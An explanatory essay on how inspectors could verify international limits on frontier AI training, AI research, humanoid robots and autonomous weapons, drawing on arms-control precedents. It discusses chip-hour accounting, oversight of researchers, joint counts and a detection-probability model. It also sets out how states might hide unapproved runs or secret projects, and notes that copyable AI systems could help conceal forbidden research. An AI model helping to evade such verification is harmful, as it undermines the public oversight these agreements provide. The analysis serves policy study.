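Suppose a data centre runs 1,000 chips for 30 days, or 720,000 chip-hours, and each chip does 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second. In that time the centre can do about 10²⁴ operations, the most that the draft superintelligence agreement would allow for one training run. If the operator proves what the chips did for 690,000 chip-hours, the other 30,000 would be enough for about 4 × 10²² operations. That is too few for a forbidden run but enough for one above 10²² operations, which would need approval under the draft. To rule out an unapproved run, the operator would have to account for just over 99% of the chip-hours. Developers can also spread a run over several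 sites, so inspectors would have to add up the unexplained hours across all sites.

Operators could prove what their chips did in several ways:

- **Repeating part of the work.** The operator keeps detailed records, and a data centre that both sides trust repeats small pieces to see whether the results match. Scher and Thiergart estimate that this needs one to five years of development. It also requires the operator to hand over code and models, which may be among a country's most closely guarded secrets.
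- **Slow connections between groups of chips.** Large-scale training usually requires thousands of chips to exchange enormous amounts of data, whereas a group of 128 can answer questions in text almost by itself. Inspectors could check the cables and leave the code alone. Scher and Thiergart think this could be ready within a year, but it might also block permitted work with images or video, and new training methods might need less communication.
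- **Controls built into or beside the chips.** A secure processor could record or restrict what each chip does. This might reveal less to inspectors than handing over code, but both sides would have to trust the processor, and it doesn't exist yet in a form that could withstand a determined state.

Progress on such equipment has been slow. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a device that would record the data going in and out of a group of chips, but the device is still a schematic design. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) recommends several layers of checks (on the chips, around them and among the staff) so that inspectors wouldn't have to rely on one invention.

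Governments that need an agreement before the verification technology is ready can partly compensate by giving inspectors more access. An inspector who is allowed to read all the code doesn't need a special processor to learn what a chip is doing. If neither side will allow that, they can switch the chips off, which is easy to check but also stops all the useful work the chips were doing.

### Watching researchers

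Chip monitoring would miss much of the research that makes AI more efficient. Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, cites an analysis of the new techniques behind the language models Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Developers had worked out about half of those techniques with the equivalent of fewer than eight H100 chips, half the number that the draft agreement would let anyone keep without monitoring. Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every group of chips that small.

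Inspectors would therefore have to pay attention to people. Scher lists 28 possible measures, though a few only support checks. Inspectors could interview researchers, review papers before publication, or work full-time inside AI companies, much as nuclear inspectors have worked at every US nuclear power plant since 1978. An AI system could read a company's code and report only whether the company broke the rules, which would protect trade secrets if both sides trusted the system. Scher also lists lie detectors, although scientists have not established that they work for screening staff.

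Governments could misuse these checks, which would also intrude more on privacy than checks on chips. The rules would also be hard to write. Barnett and colleagues think that tracking key researchers faces no technical obstacle, but that defining which research to forbid still needs a lot of work.

A research ban might deter most people even without constant surveillance. Scher guesses that making the research a crime would cut the effort going into it to between 1% and 10% of its earlier level, though he calls the figure speculative. AI systems could make that estimate too low, because they are easy to copy and much harder to detect than a team of people. A secret project that used them would need chips but few researchers who might refuse to take part or reveal the project.

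Whistleblowers may be the best chance of discovering a secret project. The American financial regulator pays them 10–30% of the penalties it collects and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. Scher suggests a similar reward for reports of forbidden AI work, with asylum for the whistleblower's family. This would require no new technology or inspectors inside laboratories, but a government couldn't know how many secret projects went unreported.

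Here is how the main checks compare, with readiness grades from Barnett and colleagues. "High" means no technical obstacle remains, "Medium" means the check needs significant work, and "Low" means it has no working prototype.

| Check | What it can detect | Readiness | What it gives away |
|---|---|---|---|
| Register of chips and shipments | Missing or unregistered chips | High | How much computing power each owner has |
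| Inspections and cameras in data centres | Chips that have moved or that nobody declared at that site | High | The layout and equipment of the site |
| Limits on training computation | A forbidden run on known chips | High for controls at the data centre, Low for controls in the chips | Little if inspectors check only cables, a lot if they need the code |
| Oversight of research | Forbidden work at known organisations | High for tracking people, Medium for monitoring their work | Unpublished ideas and much of the researchers' privacy |
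| Whistleblowers | Secret projects, including ones nobody suspected | High | Whatever the whistleblower reveals |

Governments may not be ready to accept a check even if it has a high grade. In their time estimates, Scher and Thiergart assume political will comparable to that behind the American response to the attacks of 11 September 2001, and they have low confidence in most of the estimates.

The history of nuclear arms control is somewhat encouraging. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, concludes that, with enough preparation, checks on AI would be no harder than problems nuclear inspectors have already handled. Governments would need affordable ways to check hardware without exposing secrets, and a partial inspection system that they could expand quickly in a crisis. But Baker has in mind AI development that uses thousands of specialised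 chips, so the comparison is much weaker for an experiment that needs eight chips.

### Accounting for robot joints

The International Atomic Energy Agency keeps accounts of declared nuclear material as it moves through each facility, and backs them up with visits, cameras, environmental samples and satellite images (*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, 2026). Inspectors could track robot joints in a similar way if an agreement limited how many humanoids a country could make.

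In an invented example, a factory starts the year with an empty storeroom and receives 30,000 joints. It declares 1,000 robots, which need 28 joints each, or 28,000 in total. The factory has to explain the other 2,000 joints, which are enough for 71 more robots.

| | Joints |
|---|---|
| Received, according to both the factory and its suppliers | 30,000 |
| In the 1,000 declared robots | −28,000 |
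| Unused joints that the inspector counts in the storeroom | −1,300 |
| Spares that match customers' repair records | −400 |
| Broken joints that the inspector can examine | −200 |
| Still unexplained | 100 |

The missing 100 joints could be in three undeclared humanoids, or the gap could come from a mistake in a delivery note or scrap thrown away too early. Factories that follow the rules also lose parts, so the two sides would have to agree in advance on how large a gap should lead to an investigation. A fixed percentage would become less reassuring as factories grew. In a factory a hundred times the size, the same share would be 10,000 joints, enough for 357 robots.

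The account puts an upper limit on how many extra robots the factory could have built from the joints that inspectors know about, but it doesn't cover joints from an undeclared supplier. The limit also depends on the robot's design. A four-legged robot usually has 12 joints, so the missing 100 would be enough for eight. The company would also have to reveal its suppliers, its output and how many parts it breaks, all of which would interest its competitors.

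A count would be more reliable if it began with the makers of precise reducers, the scarce gearboxes in a humanoid's joints. These gearboxes are the nearest thing in robotics to advanced chips. But many more companies could learn to make reducers than could learn to make TSMC's chips, and small attack drones don't need reducers at all. Counting reducers therefore suits a limit on humanoids, or on factories that build robots without human workers, much better than a limit on cheap weapons.

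### Permitted bodies with forbidden software

Even a perfect count of joints wouldn't show what the 1,000 declared robots can do. Inspectors could easily see a rifle mount or test a stop button. Software is much harder to check, because the same code can have civil and military uses.

An inspector could compare the software on a drone with an approved version. This would show what was on that drone that day, but the owner could install an update the following week. Even a complete copy of a learned controller wouldn't let the inspector predict everything it would do. Tests can show that a drone is able to pick its own target but can't prove that it never will. Armies would also object that anyone who examined the software closely might learn how to fool it.

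Inspectors could avoid this problem by checking attacks instead of machines. In 2013 the physicists Mark Gubrud and Jürgen Altmann, members of the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, sketched such a scheme in *Compliance Measures for an Autonomous Weapons Convention*. Altmann (2024), in *Verification Is Possible*, still argues that secure records could help prove that a person controlled an attack. The control station might save what the operator saw and commanded, then send an inspectorate a digital fingerprint of the file. If someone later questioned the attack, the army would hand over the file, and the fingerprint would show whether anyone had altered it.

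Such records are most useful when a country wants to prove its innocence. They would be harder to keep when jamming has cut the link between a drone and its operator, and they would also reveal tactics. Altmann counts about 40 countries with armed uncrewed aircraft, and attack drones are now so numerous that inspectors could examine only a tiny sample.

Gubrud and Altmann, in *Can an autonomous weapons ban be verified?*, would add routine inspections of the places where armies and companies develop, make and store remotely operated weapons. They thought these measures would be enough because the military benefits of breaking a ban were "uncertain and hypothetical". That was reasonable before the war in Ukraine gave armies a practical reason to want autonomy, but the same checks would now have to deter armies that have more to gain from breaking a ban.

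### Do weapon bans need inspectors?

Toby Walsh thinks demands for verification set too high a standard. The Australian government had said that any limit on autonomous weapons would need a way to check compliance. Walsh replied in *Taking a stand against 'killer robots'* (2016) that almost none of the UN's weapons bans have one.

Walsh's best example is the blinding laser. States adopted the protocol against it in 1995, and the protocol took effect in 1998. No international body inspects lasers, and the protocol doesn't specify a forbidden wavelength or power. Surgeons still use lasers on eyes. Yet Walsh wrote in 2016 that armies weren't using blinding lasers and that no arms company would sell one. He expected a ban on autonomous weapons to work in much the same way. Self-driving cars would remain legal, and a shared understanding of "meaningful" human control would replace a technical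 definition.

Blinding lasers were fairly easy to give up. The protocol that bans them still lets armies use lasers to measure distances, guide bombs and damage enemy sensors, even if this accidentally blinds someone. Armies also have plenty of other ways to stop a soldier. Widespread use would be hard to hide, because doctors would see the injuries. Autonomous drones are far more useful, and their wreckage may not show whether a person chose the target.

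Walsh also cites the Biological Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1975 and has no inspectors. States report on themselves, and a government that suspects another of a violation can ask the UN Security Council to investigate. The Council had never carried out such an investigation when Walsh wrote, and it rejected Russia's request for one in 2022. *Confidence-Building Measures for Artificial Intelligence* lists the convention among treaties with third-party verification, which overstates how much outside checking it provides.

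The convention's history weakens his argument, because the norm did not restrain one of the treaty's most important members. The Soviet Union helped to negotiate the convention, joined it, and then secretly ran the largest biological weapons programme in history, much of it in institutes that officially did civilian research. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military site in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. The Soviet government blamed bad meat. Western governments learned how large the programme was only after a senior scientist, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected to Britain in 1989. President Boris Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that the programme had existed.

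The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, has a system for checking compliance, which the biological treaty lacks. Members declare their stocks and relevant factories, and inspectors from a permanent organisation in The Hague can examine records and interview staff. Any member can also demand a short-notice inspection of any site in another member state, which has no right to refuse. By July 2023 members had destroyed all the chemical weapons they had declared, and inspectors had confirmed it.

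Inspectors did not stop all cheating on the Chemical Weapons Convention, however. Syria joined in 2013, and the treaty organisation's investigators later concluded that the Syrian air force had used sarin and chlorine in 2017. Scher notes that no country has used its right to demand a short-notice inspection. Governments may fear political damage if they accuse another country and inspectors find nothing. An AI or robot agreement that included this right could have the same problem, especially if the accused government could demand a visit to the accuser's own laboratories in return.

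### When a norm can do without checks

According to Gubrud and Altmann, the amount of checking a weapons agreement needs depends on how much military value the weapon has, how hard it is to tell from legal ones, and what norms already exist. A small calculation shows how these fit together. Let G be what a government gains from a violation that stays secret, P what it loses if others find out in time to respond, and q the chance that they do. Cheating doesn't pay, on average, if

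q > G ÷ (G + P)

The numbers below are invented.

| | Gain (G) | Loss if caught (P) | Chance of detection needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blinding lasers | 1 | 9 | 10% |
| Autonomous drones | 30 | 10 | 75% |
| Autonomous drones, with a much stronger norm | 30 | 90 | 25% |
| Superintelligence | 990 | 10 | 99% |

Even without official inspectors, journalists, doctors and defectors might have a 10% chance of exposing a violation, so Walsh is right about weapons like the blinding laser. But they probably wouldn't have a 75% chance. A stronger norm helps because it increases the penalty for getting caught, but only if other governments punish a violator they may need as an ally.

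Detection also has to come in time. If a country secretly arms a few hundred robot dogs, others can wait to respond until the first one appears in public and lose little. A ban on private owners arming robots is therefore a good candidate for a norm without international inspectors, since ordinary police could enforce it. Other countries would notice a factory that builds robots without people before it became dangerous, provided that inspectors could visit once satellites or sales records raised suspicion.

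Superintelligence is different because a single successful secret project might be enough, and nobody credibly promises 99% from any combination of the proposed checks. But G is the gain a government expects, and a government that expected to lose control of a superintelligence would put G below zero. It would still want inspectors in countries whose leaders were more optimistic.
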